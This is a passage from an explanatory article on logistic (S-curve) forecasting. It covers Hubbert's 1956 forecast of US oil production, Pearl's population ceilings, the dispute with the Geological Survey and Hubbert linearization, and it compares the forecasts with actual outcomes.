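# Hubbert curves and logistic substitution models: how they forecast oil production and technology shares, and how the forecasts turned out

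## The logistic curve and why its ceiling is hard to see in advance

Hubbert curves and logistic substitution models are long-range forecasting methods that assume growth follows an S-shaped curve up to a fixed ceiling. M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, used the curve in 1956 to forecast when US oil production would peak. Cesare Marchetti and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, used it in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (1979) to project how energy sources such as coal, oil and gas replace one another.

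Three numbers define the S-shaped logistic curve: the initial growth rate, the date of the midpoint and the height of the ceiling. Much of the method's appeal is that anyone with a run of past data can estimate all three and draw the rest of the curve. But the ceiling has almost no effect on the data until growth has visibly slowed, and by then much of what a forecaster wanted to predict has already happened.

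### The logistic equation

Let Q be a quantity that grows over time, such as the population of a country or the oil extracted from a region so far. The logistic equation gives its rate of growth:

dQ/dt = rQ(1 − Q/K)

Here dQ/dt is the amount added per year, K is the ceiling, and r is the initial growth rate (r = 0.1 means 10 percent a year). The factor rQ alone would produce exponential growth, because the amount added each year would stay proportional to the amount already there. The factor (1 − Q/K), the fraction of the ceiling still unfilled, slows that growth. It is close to 1 when Q is small, one half when Q is half of K, and zero when Q reaches K.

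Jones and Willms, in *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil*, give the two factors a physical interpretation for oil. They treat the oil extracted so far as a rough measure of the size of the oil economy, including its equipment, uses and customers, and that size drives further growth. The other factor, the fraction of the oil still in the ground, slows growth because oil gets harder to extract as that fraction shrinks. This interpretation is plausible, but no one has derived it as a law from geology.

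Dividing both sides by Q gives the percentage growth rate, r(1 − Q/K), which falls along a straight line from r to zero as Q rises to K. Percentage growth therefore declines from the start, long before yearly additions do. Hubbert linearization estimates ultimate recovery from production records by extending the straight line to zero.

The solution of the equation is

Q(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

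where m is the midpoint, the year in which Q reaches half its ceiling. Oil forecasters rely on three properties of this curve:

- Growth is fastest at half the ceiling. Plotted against Q, the expression rQ(1 − Q/K) is a parabola that equals zero at Q = 0 and at Q = K, so its top lies midway, at K/2.
- The peak rate is rK/4. Putting Q = K/2 into the equation gives r × K/2 × 1/2.
- The yearly curve is symmetric. The amount still missing ten years after the midpoint equals the amount already reached ten years before it, and the growth rate depends only on the product of those two amounts. Yearly additions fall after the peak exactly as they rose before it.

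### Barrels in the ground and shares of a market

When forecasters apply the curve to oil, Q is cumulative production, all the oil extracted up to a given date. The ceiling K is ultimate recovery, the total that anyone will ever extract. Yearly production, dQ/dt, follows a symmetric bell shape known as the Hubbert curve, and the area under it is K. On these assumptions, production peaks when half the recoverable oil has been extracted. Nobody knows K beforehand, so the forecaster must either estimate it from geology or infer it from the production record.

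The ceiling K is easier to set for market shares. If f is the fraction of a market that a new technology holds, K is usually 1, or 100 percent, because a new way of making steel, for example, can at most replace the old way entirely. The equation then simplifies to df/dt = rf(1 − f), and the forecaster has only r and m left to estimate. A newer rival can still stop the growth well below 100 percent.

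Forecasters like to draw such data on a log-odds plot, a graph of ln(f/(1 − f)) against time. The ratio f/(1 − f) is the odds, the new technology's share divided by everyone else's. If f is logistic, a little algebra gives

ln(f/(1 − f)) = r(t − m)

which is a straight line with slope r. The line crosses zero when the share is 50 percent. At a share of 1 percent the odds are 1 to 99, and ln(1/99) is about −4.6. Going from 1 to 50 percent therefore takes 4.6/r years, and going from 50 to 99 percent takes the same time again. Marchetti and Nakicenovic call the first of these intervals the time constant. They put it at about 100 years for a new energy source in the world as a whole, which corresponds to r of about 0.046.

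They warn that the plot is very sensitive at the top and bottom. The step from 1 to 2 percent takes up as much height as the step from 50 to 67 percent. The plot's low sensitivity near the middle gets less attention. On a chart that runs from 1 to 99 percent, a miss of five percentage points near the middle moves a dot by only about 2 percent of the chart's height, so a forecast can be wrong by an amount that matters a great deal to an oil or gas company and still sit very close to the line.

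It isn't always clear whether to fit the curve to a cumulative total or to the figures for each period. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, tried both on Microsoft's revenue. A logistic fitted to quarterly revenue predicts a plateau, whereas one fitted to cumulative revenue predicts that quarterly revenue will rise, peak and decline towards zero. Modis, who estimated that he had made 15,000 to 20,000 logistic fits over 22 years, wrote that the choice depends on the forecaster's judgment about whether the thing being forecast is transient. Hubbert's choice of cumulative production is easier to defend than most because each barrel of oil can be extracted only once.

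### Two curves with the same beginning

Two logistic curves have the same growth rate, r = 0.1. One has a ceiling of 1,000 and reaches its midpoint in year 50. The other has a ceiling of 2,000 and reaches its midpoint in year 56.9.

| Year | Ceiling 1,000 | Ceiling 2,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.0 | 18.2 | 1% |
| 20 | 47 | 49 | 3% |
| 30 | 119 | 127 | 7% |
| 40 | 269 | 312 | 16% |
| 50 | 500 | 668 | 34% |
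| 100 | 993 | 1,974 | 99% |

The two histories are nearly identical for thirty years, although one has twice the ceiling of the other. This is because, while Q is small, it is approximately K × e^(−rm) × e^(rt), so the ceiling K and the midpoint m affect the early data only through the product K × e^(−rm). Doubling K and delaying the midpoint by ln 2/r years, here 6.9, leaves that product unchanged. Early data can therefore reveal the growth rate r quite well, but they cannot distinguish a low ceiling that arrives soon from a high one that arrives later.

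The example also shows which forecasts suffer most. The higher curve peaks at 50 units a year where the lower one peaks at 25, but the dates of the two peaks are only seven years apart. A forecaster who got the ceiling wrong by a factor of two would still have named roughly the right decade for the peak, and would have been badly wrong about its height and about everything after it. (With slower growth the dates are further apart: at r = 0.05 the delay would be 14 years.)

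Errors in real data make the ceiling even harder to estimate. Cook (2025), in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, generated 16 random points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, added a small random error to each, and used a standard fitting program to estimate the ceiling. The program found no answer when the points came only from the part of the curve below 12 percent of the ceiling, or when they reached up to the midpoint. With points up to 88 percent of the ceiling, repeated runs gave estimates from 0.83 to 1.70. With points up to 95 percent, the range narrowed to between 0.90 and 1.18.

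Cook's test was harsh because its random errors had a standard deviation of 0.05, larger than the curve itself over most of the left tail. But more data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. One reader of the post reran the test with 10,000 points from the left tail and recovered the growth rate to within about 10 percent, but the ceiling and midpoint remained poorly determined because a change in one could offset a change in the other.

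*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994) gives a more favourable estimate, based on some 35,000 fits to simulated data. Modis reports that if the data cover about half of the curve and each point is accurate to about 10 percent, the fitted ceiling is within 20 percent of the true value, at 95 percent confidence. That is usable, but for oil, half of the curve means production has already peaked. Modis adds that fitting programs tend to make the curve flatten as early and as low as the data allow. To compensate, he makes several fits with different weights on the data and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later.

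### Fit and forecast

A close fit to past data is therefore weak evidence for a forecast of where growth will stop. Both curves in the table would fit thirty years of ordinary data about equally well, and so would many others with ceilings in between or far above. A close fit mainly shows that the early growth was roughly exponential and perhaps starting to slow.

Jones and Willms fitted a logistic curve to the world's cumulative oil production from 1965 to 2016 and found a best ceiling of 1,922.5 Gb (gigabarrels, or billions of barrels). The curve follows the data closely, with a typical error of about 20 Gb in a total that had reached 1,423 Gb. Yet adding the 1,707 Gb of proved reserves to the oil already extracted gives more than 3,100 Gb. Reserve figures are open to doubt because they depend on uncertain geology and sometimes on politics, but the curve also conflicts with the production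 data. It puts the peak in 2001, and its parameters imply production of about 24 Gb in 2016, when actual production was 35.2 Gb and still rising. A running total smooths out yearly changes, so a curve can fit it well and still miss the yearly rate by a third.

A better check is the hold-out test, in which the forecaster fits the model to early data only and then compares its projection with later data. This imitates a real forecast, where the later data don't exist yet. But a model can pass the test for a few decades and then fail, as has happened with the logistic curve itself.

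The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst introduced the curve in 1838 to describe population growth, and named it "logistic" in 1845. In his reasoning, as translated by Shulman (1997) in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*, a population with plenty of good land grows by a constant percentage, which falls once land becomes scarce. Verhulst admitted that one could make endless hypotheses about how it falls, and he chose the simplest, a straight line. He fitted the curve by passing it through three census figures. Cramer (2003), in *The origins and development of the logit model*, reports that this gave a maximum population of 6.6 million for Belgium and 40 million for France. When Cramer was writing, the actual populations were 10.2 million and 58.7 million. In 1847 Verhulst changed his formula for how growth slows and got a maximum of 9.5 million for Belgium.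 This second curve also matched the historical data (Adam Kucharski, *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up?*, Nautilus, 2015), so two formulas that agreed with the record gave ceilings more than 40 percent apart.

Other scholars largely forgot the work until 1920, when Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed, a biologist and a statistician at Johns Hopkins University, independently derived the same curve. They fitted it to the United States censuses from 1790 to 1910 and obtained a ceiling of 197 million. They did the calculation before the 1920 census, so every later count tested the curve on data not used to fit it. *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (Pearl, Reed and Kish, 1940) compared the projections with three new counts, then refitted the curve to all the data up to 1940, which lowered the ceiling to 184 million. The table below sets both curves against the counts, in millions. The counts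 from 1950 on come from the Census Bureau's table *Population: 1790 to 1990*, which includes Alaska and Hawaii (together less than a million people in 1940).

| Census | Curve from 1790–1910 data | Curve from 1790–1940 data | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | in the fit | 105.7 |
| 1930 | 122.4 | in the fit | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | in the fit | 131.4 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 179.3 |
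| 1970 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 203.3 |

For thirty years the forecast was very good, with errors of less than 4 percent. Over the next thirty it fell 17 percent short, and by 1970 the population had passed the supposed ceiling. Adding three more censuses to the fit made the later forecasts worse. The population grew only 7.3 percent in the 1930s, the slowest decade in the series, and in the refitted curve that slowdown became part of the approach to a limit. Growth then rebounded to 14.5 percent in the 1940s and 18.5 percent in the 1950s. Pearl and colleagues wrote in 1940 that both curves fitted the sixteen counts very well and that they could not say which would forecast 1950 better; the 1950 count exceeded both forecasts.

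Pearl's defence was that the forecast held only as long as the conditions of growth did not change seriously, and that if they did he would derive a new curve. This condition is reasonable, but it takes away most of the forecast's value, since nobody could tell in 1910 whether conditions would change. The 20 percent margin of Debecker and Modis does not allow for such changes, because it covers only errors in estimating a ceiling that exists and does not change. In 1910 the population stood at 47 percent of Pearl's ceiling, close to the half of the curve that their rule requires. Yet the US Census Bureau, in *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026), put the population at 341.8 million in July 2025, 73 percent above that ceiling.

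Pearl's ceiling for the world, 2 billion people, did even worse, since the population had passed it by 1930. Kucharski cites the mathematician Joel Cohen, who in 1995 collected dozens of estimates of how many people the Earth could support, which ranged from under 1 billion to over 1 trillion. Cohen objected that forecasters had treated K as a constant, although irrigation, ore discoveries and new machines change how many people the land can support. Hubbert had one advantage over Pearl, because he could ask geologists how much oil there was and use the curve only for the timing.

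## Hubbert's 1956 forecast of United States oil production

On 8 March 1956, Hubbert told about five hundred oilmen in San Antonio that US oil production, which had been rising for nearly a century, would peak within ten to fifteen years (*The Oracle of Oil*, Popular Science's extract from Mason Inman's biography of Hubbert). The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, hosted the meeting, and Hubbert was chief consultant in general geology at Shell's research company in Houston. The National Academy of Sciences had elected him a member the year before for his research on geophysical fluid dynamics and hydrocarbon resources (Manga, 2023, *M. King Hubbert*). His paper, *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (Hubbert, 1956), also covered coal, natural gas and world oil, which he expected to peak around 2000, but the US oil forecast made him famous. US production did peak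 in 1970, then declined until 2008, recovered, and passed its 1970 level in 2018.

### Six rectangles

US crude oil production grew by 7.9 percent a year from 1880 to 1930, doubling every 8.7 years, and more slowly after that. By the end of 1955 the country had extracted 52.5 billion barrels, about half of it in the previous sixteen years. Hubbert thought that such fast growth misled people about how long it could last, and he wanted a way to project production that didn't rely on the recent trend.

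Hubbert used two facts about any resource that exists in a fixed amount. Production is zero before extraction starts and zero again once the resource is exhausted, and the area under the curve of yearly production between those dates equals ultimate recovery. These facts do not determine the curve's shape, and Hubbert wrote that production might pass through "one or several maxima" before it declined.

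Hubbert had to rely on geologists' estimates for the area under the curve, which represents all the oil that will ever be produced. Lewis Weeks of the Standard Oil Company of New Jersey had estimated 110 Gb for the land area of the United States, assuming the production practices of about 1948. Hubbert raised this to 130 Gb because recovery had improved since then. For the seabed, the US Geological Survey had estimated 15 Gb. Replacing its figure for California with a higher one from the state's own geologists gave 17 Gb, which Hubbert rounded up to 20, for a total of 150 Gb. As a check, he took the oil geologist Wallace Pratt's estimate of 170 Gb for all petroleum liquids, including those from natural gas, and scaled it down to crude oil alone, which gave 144 Gb.

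He then plotted production on a grid in which each rectangle was 1 Gb a year high and 25 years wide, and so represented 25 Gb. Ultimate recovery of 150 Gb equaled six rectangles, and past production had filled 2.1 of them. Production was still growing, so the curve had to rise somewhat further and then fall gradually because old fields lose output slowly. Hubbert drew a curve by hand that fit these conditions and filled the remaining 3.9 rectangles. It peaked in about 1965 at roughly 2.7 Gb a year, and he thought it almost impossible to draw a curve that differed much.

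A rough calculation shows how the remaining oil limited the date of the peak. The country produced 2.42 Gb in 1955. If production climbs steadily to 2.7 Gb in 1965, it uses up about 26 of the remaining 97.5 Gb and leaves 72 Gb for the decline. If production then falls by a constant percentage each year, the total produced during the decline equals the peak rate divided by that percentage. The 72 Gb therefore allows a decline of 3.8 percent a year, which halves output about every 18 years. If the peak comes in 1975 instead, at 3.2 Gb, the climb uses up 56 Gb and leaves 41 Gb, so production has to fall by almost 8 percent a year and halve every nine years. A peak much later than 1965 would therefore require a steeper decline than Hubbert considered realistic.

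Hubbert also drew a second curve for a total of 200 Gb, in case his 150 Gb estimate was too low. The extra 50 Gb was equal to eight oil fields the size of East Texas, but it moved the peak only to about 1970. Most of it went into a longer and gentler decline. The second curve peaks at about 3 Gb a year, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away* (2011).

Hubbert used the same method for Texas and for natural gas. He assigned Texas 40 percent of the national totals, or 60 Gb of oil and 340 trillion cubic feet of gas, and expected its oil to peak in about 1965 and its gas in about 1970. For national gas production, he adopted Pratt's ultimate recovery of 850 trillion cubic feet. The ratio of gas to oil in proved reserves gave a similar total of 860 trillion, but the ratio in current production gave only 540 trillion. Gas production was about 10 trillion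 cubic feet a year and rising steeply. Hubbert judged that it could reach at most about 14 trillion and still leave enough gas for a long decline, which put the national gas peak at about 1970 too.

### When the logistic formula came in

Hubbert's 1956 oil forecast contains no logistic equation, although many accounts assume that it does. *Learn strengths, weaknesses to understand Hubbert curve* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2000) credits the 1956 work with introducing the bell curve that bears his name. In *Hubbert's model* (2005), a two-part article in the same journal, the physicist and energy consultant Alfred Cavallo attributed the logistic curve to Hubbert, citing the 1956 paper and a later one. Richard Duncan correctly objected in a letter to the journal, *Hubbert's graphical-heuristic method (1956)*, that the 1956 curve for US oil is not symmetric about its 1970 peak, whereas a logistic production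 curve must be. Hubbert later explained that he had used no equation in 1956 and had assumed nothing about symmetry.

Three years after the San Antonio talk, Hubbert tried a different approach, again without an equation. In *Techniques of Prediction with Applications to Petroleum Industry* (Hubbert, 1959), he reported that since 1925 US production had followed discovery with a nearly constant delay of 10 to 11 years. Discovery had peaked in 1952 or 1953, so he expected production to peak in about 1963. This forecast was seven years too early.

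Hubbert first used the logistic equation in 1962, in a report on energy resources for the National Academy of Sciences, which President Kennedy had asked for advice on natural resources. Estimates of ultimate recovery then ranged from 150 to 590 Gb, and Hubbert wanted to base his on the industry's own records. He fitted the curve to cumulative discoveries (oil already produced plus proved reserves), trying different ceilings until the points on a log-odds plot formed a straight line. This gave a ceiling K of 170 Gb and a growth rate r of 0.0687, with the midpoint of discovery in 1957. Production lagged discovery by 10.5 years, so he expected it to peak in 1967 or 1968 at rK/4, or 2.9 Gb a year.

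Discovery data made it possible to estimate the ceiling sooner. By the end of 1961 the industry had discovered 99 Gb, or 58 percent of the fitted ceiling, so the discovery record already included the bend that the production record did not yet show. Production data alone could not have determined the ceiling. Cavallo fitted logistic curves with ceilings from 150 to 600 Gb to US production from 1911 to 1961, and they all fit almost equally well, with r² (where 1 is a perfect fit) ranging from 0.9991 to 0.9946. The best fit was the 150 Gb curve, which peaks in 1964.

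Hubbert drew his 1956 curves by hand. *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (Deming, 2023) describes them correctly but dates his formal use of the logistic to 1982, twenty years too late. In 1982 Hubbert published a full derivation. He wrote yearly production as a sum of powers of cumulative production Q, with unknown coefficients. Production is zero when Q is zero, so there is no constant term. Production must also return to zero when Q reaches ultimate recovery, and the simplest expression that does so is the logistic equation, which has one term in Q and one in Q². Hubbert added that real production did not have to follow it.

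### The dispute with the Geological Survey

The 1956 talk alarmed the industry, and estimates of US ultimate recovery soon began to climb. In 1957 Richard Gonzalez, writing in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*, predicted that Hubbert's range of 150 to 200 Gb would prove too low and cited a Department of the Interior figure of 300 Gb. Others published estimates of 400 Gb, and by 1961 the highest was 590 Gb. Hubbert thought that his critics had little new evidence and were raising the total because that was the only way to avoid an early peak. Some of them were right that his total was too low.

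Vincent McKelvey, then assistant chief geologist of the US Geological Survey, gave the Academy committee the 590 Gb figure as the Survey's official estimate. It rested on work by his colleague A. D. Zapp, who estimated that adequately exploring the country would take about 5 billion feet of drilling. The industry had drilled about 1.1 billion feet, and Zapp assumed that the rest would find oil at the same average rate, close to 120 barrels per foot.

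Hubbert tested that assumption by measuring how much oil the industry had found per foot of exploratory drilling. The first 400 million feet had found 200 to 300 barrels per foot. The figure fell to about 35 by the mid-1960s and below 9 by 1977, when 2 billion feet had been drilled. He extended this decline to zero and estimated ultimate recovery at 168 Gb in 1967 and 172 Gb a few years later, close to the 170 Gb from his logistic fit. This was his best evidence against the Survey, since the big fields had clearly been found first, but it covered only the kinds of rock that the industry was drilling.

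McKelvey argued more generally in *Science* in 1959 that human ingenuity could enlarge usable resources by an amount nobody could predict. For about five years after 1962 he and a colleague kept publishing totals of around 600 Gb, and in 1971, after production had peaked, he became the Survey's director. Arab producers embargoed oil exports to the United States in October 1973, prices quadrupled, and Hubbert became a public figure. *Hubbert's peak* (Priest 2014), a history of the debate, describes how he came to be seen as a prophet, with followers who prepared for the end of oil.

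The Carter administration pressed McKelvey to resign, and he left the directorship at the start of 1978. *Science* reported this as close to a firing, and Deming quotes a letter in which Hubbert said that McKelvey had been caught out by his own misinformation. According to a 2014 conference abstract, *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy*, officials then used Hubbert's forecasts to deny subsidies to domestic exploration companies, arguing that little was left to find. In the abstract's account, both men's stubbornness deprived the country of a balanced assessment.

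McKelvey's side was wrong about domestic supply. The Survey had maintained that domestic oil would meet demand through the end of the century, and by Hubbert's calculation a total of 590 Gb would have put the peak close to 2000. *An Experiment To Evaluate Methods For Estimating Fossil Fuel Resources* (Sterman and Richardson, 1983) also favoured Hubbert. It applied both sides' methods to data from a computer model of world oil in which the true total was known. Hubbert's method could give an accurate total twenty years before the peak, while the Survey's method of geological analogy gave one that was too high. But that result depends on how well the model represents improvements in technology, which is what Hubbert and McKelvey disagreed about.

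### The forecast against the record

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes separate figures for Alaska and the lower 48 states, which matters because Hubbert's 150 Gb and 200 Gb estimates excluded Alaska. The table gives yearly production in Gb. Figures up to 1977 come from EIA's *Crude Oil Production and Crude Oil Well Productivity, Selected Years, 1954-2010*, and those from 2019 on come from EIA's *U.S. Crude Oil Supply & Disposition*.

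| Year | Lower 48 | Alaska | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 2.48 | 0 | 2.48 |
| 1965 | 2.84 | 0.01 | 2.85 |
| 1970 | 3.43 | 0.08 | 3.52 |
| 1977 | 2.84 | 0.17 | 3.01 |
| 2019 | 4.32 | 0.17 | 4.49 |
| 2021 | 3.97 | 0.16 | 4.13 |
| 2024 | 4.68 | 0.15 | 4.83 |

U.S. crude oil production reached a record 13.6 million barrels a day in 2025, or about 5 Gb for the year, according to EIA's *U.S. crude oil production rose in 2025, setting new record* (2026). The agency expects 14.1 million barrels a day in 2027, according to Rigzone's *USA Oil Output Expected to Average 14MM Bpd in 2027*.

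Hubbert's 1956 forecasts compare with these figures as follows. Paired numbers are for the 150 Gb and 200 Gb cases, respectively.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Oil peak, lower 48 | about 1965 or 1970 | 1970 |
| Height of the peak, Gb a year | about 2.7 or 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Oil production in 2019, Gb | below 0.4 or 0.8 | 4.3 |
| Ultimate recovery, Gb | 150 or 200 | about 240 by the end of 2025, and rising |
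| Texas oil peak | about 1965 | 1972, since surpassed |
| Gas peak | about 1970, at 14 trillion cubic feet | 1973, at 22.6 trillion, since surpassed |

Hubbert's higher case correctly put the peak in 1970. His lower case, which he treated as the main one, was five years early. Alaska produced too little oil in 1970 to affect the date of the peak.

Production in the lower 48 peaked about 14 percent above the higher curve. Part of the difference arises because EIA counts lease condensate, a light oil that separates from natural gas near the well. Without it, the peak was about 3.2 Gb, or 8 percent above the curve. The 21 percent rise in output just before the peak, from 1965 to 1970, was a bigger surprise, because the lower curve was already falling in those years.

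The decline after 1970 was at first close to the forecast. With production of 3 Gb in 1970 and ultimate recovery of 200 Gb, a steady decline of about 2.8 percent a year would have used up the remaining oil. Production in the lower 48 fell by an average of 2.7 percent a year from 1970 to 1977, but the decline then slowed. Deming puts the low point at 1.8 Gb in 2008, including Alaska, while the steady decline would have given about 1 Gb. Hubbert had said in 1956 that better recovery methods would probably slow the decline without moving the peak, so this part of the error was in the direction he expected.

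Hubbert did not expect production to recover, but it rose again from 2009, mainly because of tight oil, which companies extract from shale and other low-permeability rock by drilling horizontally and fracturing the rock with high-pressure fluid. EIA's *Five states accounted for about 56% of total U.S. crude oil production* (2012) attributes the large gains in North Dakota and Texas in 2011 mostly to these two techniques. By 2024 the lower 48 states were producing 36 percent more than at the 1970 peak. Deming calculates that total US production in 2019 was more than 13 times the level on Hubbert's lower curve and more than 6 times that on the higher one.

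Both of Hubbert's 1956 totals for ultimate recovery were too low. Deming gives cumulative US production of 239 Gb by 2021, and EIA's yearly figures bring it to about 258 Gb by the end of 2025. Alaska accounts for roughly 20 Gb of that, leaving close to 240 Gb for the lower 48. In 1980 Hubbert still estimated only 163 Gb for the lower 48, give or take 2 Gb, though he allowed that estimates up to 20 percent higher might be within the range of geological and technological uncertainty. The lower 48 have now produced nearly 50 percent more than his central figure, but less than half of McKelvey's 590 Gb.

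Hubbert's forecast for Texas oil did worse than his national one because he gave only the lower case for the state. Texas production peaked seven years after his date, and tight oil has since raised it well above that peak and taken cumulative output past the 60 Gb he had allowed. His gas forecast missed the date of the peak by only three years, but the actual peak was 61 percent higher than he had forecast. As output grew, he raised the forecast peak to 18–20 trillion cubic feet in about 1977 (in the 1962 report) and then to 24 trillion in about 1975 (using data to 1972). Gas production fell after its 1973 peak and later stabilised. By 2011, when it would have been falling for four decades on Hubbert's 1956 curve, it had reached about 23.9 trillion cubic feet, according to World Oil (2012).

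### Why the date was right

Geology is part of the answer. By the 1950s the lower 48 were the most thoroughly explored large oil region in the world, and the industry had already found most of its giant fields. Cavallo notes that discoveries of large fields had dropped from about five a year in the late 1940s to about one a year in the 1950s. The 1970s tested this explanation, since the price of oil quadrupled and production in the lower 48 kept falling anyway. Higher prices did not bring back the old growth because, with the technology of the time, there were no more easy barrels to bring into production quickly. (Companies could also earn more by exploring abroad, as Cavallo points out, so the test isn't perfectly clean.)

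A higher total delays a logistic peak only modestly, which also made the date easier to forecast. With Hubbert's r of 0.0687, raising the total from 150 to 200 Gb delays the peak by 4.2 years, close to the five he got by hand, and raising it to 300 Gb delays the peak by ten. Hubbert estimated that a total of 300 Gb would put the peak at about 1978, and Cavallo gets 1982 from the logistic for 350 Gb. So almost anyone who used the method with a total between 150 and 350 Gb would have predicted a peak between the mid-1960s and the early 1980s. Hubbert's contribution was to predict a peak in this period when most oilmen expected no shortage before 2000, and that prediction holds up even though his totals do not.

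Hubbert's accuracy about the exact year is less impressive. In 1956 he published two possible dates for the peak, and production peaked on the later one. His next two forecasts, in 1959 and 1962, used more data but put the peak earlier, at about 1963 and 1967–68. All his published dates except the later 1956 one were roughly right but a few years early.

The peak year also depended on how regulators limited production. Since the 1930s the Texas Railroad Commission, the state's oil regulator, and similar bodies elsewhere had held production to what buyers would take at a high price. In 1961 US wells produced about 7.1 million barrels a day under these quotas and could have produced another 3.6 million, by a measure that ignores pipeline and storage limits. The total, 10.7 million barrels a day, is more than the country produced in 1970. If the regulators had let everyone pump at full capacity,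 production might have peaked in the early 1960s, at a higher level, whatever the ultimate recovery was.

Imports took sales from domestic producers in the late 1950s, because foreign oil could land at East Coast ports for 60 to 70 percent less than US crude. Cavallo points out that US production stayed below 7.1 million barrels a day from 1956 to 1961 while consumption rose by about 12 percent. In March 1959 the Eisenhower administration imposed mandatory limits on imports, and domestic production began to grow again. Cavallo argues that without those limits production would in effect have peaked in 1957, with plenty of oil still in the ground. Imports still rose from 1.2 to 2.5 million barrels a day between 1955 and 1965, according to EIA's *Petroleum Overview, Selected Years, 1949-2011*. After 1970 imports filled the growing gap between demand and domestic supply, so consumers hardly noticed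 the peak, and no sudden shortage raised prices and changed the incentives to drill.

Cavallo concludes that the forecast worked because several conditions held at once. Prices were affordable for consumers and very profitable for producers, market rules were stable, demand grew by 4 to 5 percent a year, imports were available, and Hubbert had a reasonable estimate of the oil that companies could extract easily. Cavallo proposes treating the ceiling as the most accessible oil under given economic and political conditions, and the model as an economic one. This seems to describe what Hubbert got right better than "ultimate recovery" does, because 150 to 200 Gb was a fair estimate of the oil that could shape production before the 1980s but a poor estimate of the total the country would eventually produce.

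Hubbert also forecast natural gas production in the United States. In the 1960s the Federal Power Commission held the price of gas sold across state lines at less than a third of the price of oil with the same energy content. Companies had little reason to look for gas, and most of the gas they sold came out of the ground along with oil, so gas production peaked soon after oil production did. Between 1973 and 1983 the price of gas at the well rose almost sixfold. Production fell at first and then stabilised, and Cavallo wrote in 2005 that it was about twice what Hubbert's model had predicted. Hubbert's date for the gas peak was therefore nearly right in good part because of a price ceiling that he had not modelled.

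### Oil producible by the methods of the time

Hubbert's defenders reply that he forecast a peak in conventional oil, which has not been surpassed, so tight oil doesn't count against him. In the 1956 paper he described his reserve figures as oil "producible by methods now in use", and he noted that those methods recovered only about a third of the oil underground. AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, makes this case and attributes the production above his curve since 1985 mainly to Alaska, which he had left out, and to wells far offshore in the Gulf of Mexico. Tight oil now makes up well over half of US output, and without it production in the lower 48 states has never come close to its 1970 level again.

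This reply is fair to the text and explains most of what happened after 2009, but it does not justify Hubbert's totals. Cavallo put cumulative production in the lower 48 at about 170 Gb in 2002, before tight oil mattered, and it was growing by about 1.8 Gb a year. It had already passed Hubbert's lower total of 150 Gb, and would have passed the higher one of 200 Gb by about 2020 if that rate had held. Hubbert had also raised Weeks's estimate by 20 Gb to reflect better recovery, so his total already included some progress in technique. Nor did he present the forecast as conditional when he returned to it. In 1980 he wrote that estimates two or three times his own no longer deserved to be taken seriously as science, a remark he could not have justified with a forecast limited to the methods of 1956.

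The 1956 paper itself contains a warning about new methods. Hubbert showed two states as examples of how production rises and falls. Ohio peaked in about 1896 and then declined slowly. Illinois peaked around 1910, declined for 25 years and then, after geologists began using the seismograph to look beneath the glacial soil, reached a second peak in 1940 that was about four times as high as the first. He even predicted that a third cycle was due in Illinois, and it came in the following decade, when companies flooded old fields with water to push out more oil. Deming's main criticism is that Hubbert knew all this and still drew the national curve with a single peak, as if the United States were Ohio. (Ohio has since had its own second cycle. In 2019 it produced more than 27 million barrels, above its 1890s peak.)

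Hubbert later argued that a small region can have an irregular production curve, but a large region's curve should be smooth with one main peak because the ups and downs of its thousands of fields mostly cancel out. This reasoning holds when fields rise and fall independently. But horizontal drilling and fracturing raised production in North Dakota and Texas at the same time, and no decline elsewhere was large enough to offset the increase.

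Deming also thinks ideology led Hubbert to expect scarcity, because in the 1930s he had helped to found technocracy, a movement that wanted engineers to run the economy in place of markets. His ideology may have affected how long he held on to his estimates, but it cannot explain the 1956 figures, because he based them on estimates by Weeks and Pratt, who were senior oil company geologists.

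## Forecasts of a world oil peak fitted to past production

Hubbert's 1956 paper also forecast world production, and that forecast failed much sooner than his US one. He took the world's ultimate recovery to be 1,250 Gb and expected production to peak in about 2000 at 12.5 Gb a year, two and a half times the 1956 rate. Jones and Willms report in *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* that world production passed 12.5 Gb a year in 1966, 34 years before the forecast peak. Cumulative production passed 1,250 Gb in 2011, and annual production was still rising.

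Hubbert's ceiling and growth rate were both too low, and these errors partly cancelled in the date of his peak. A peak of 12.5 Gb under a ceiling of 1,250 Gb implies an initial growth rate r of only 4 percent a year, whereas world output grew by about 7 percent a year in the 1950s and 1960s. Had he foreseen that growth and kept his ceiling, he would have put the peak well before 2000. The world had extracted half of his 1,250 Gb by the late 1980s. In 1969 he raised the ceiling to between 1,350 and 2,100 Gb and expected a peak of 25 to 37 Gb a year between 1990 and 2000. Production was about 27 Gb in 2000 and kept rising. Growth had slowed sharply after the price rises of 1973 and 1979, so any given amount of oil lasted longer.

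### Hubbert linearization

Later forecasters often let the production record supply the ceiling. The usual tool was Hubbert linearization, which Hubbert described in 1982 and the geologist Kenneth Deffeyes, a former colleague of his at Shell, popularised in the 2000s. It relies on the straight-line form of the logistic equation. With P for yearly production and Q for cumulative production, that is

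P/Q = r(1 − Q/K) = r − (r/K)Q

A forecaster uses it as follows.

1. For each year, divide production by cumulative production.
2. Plot the result against cumulative production.
3. Fit a straight line to the part of the record that looks straight. The early points jump about because Q is still small, so the forecaster has to choose a starting year.
4. Extend the line to the left until Q is zero. Its height there is r.
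5. Extend it to the right until P/Q is zero. Production has then stopped, so the value of Q at that point is the ultimate recovery, K.
6. Look up the year in which cumulative production reaches K/2, which is the forecast date of the peak.

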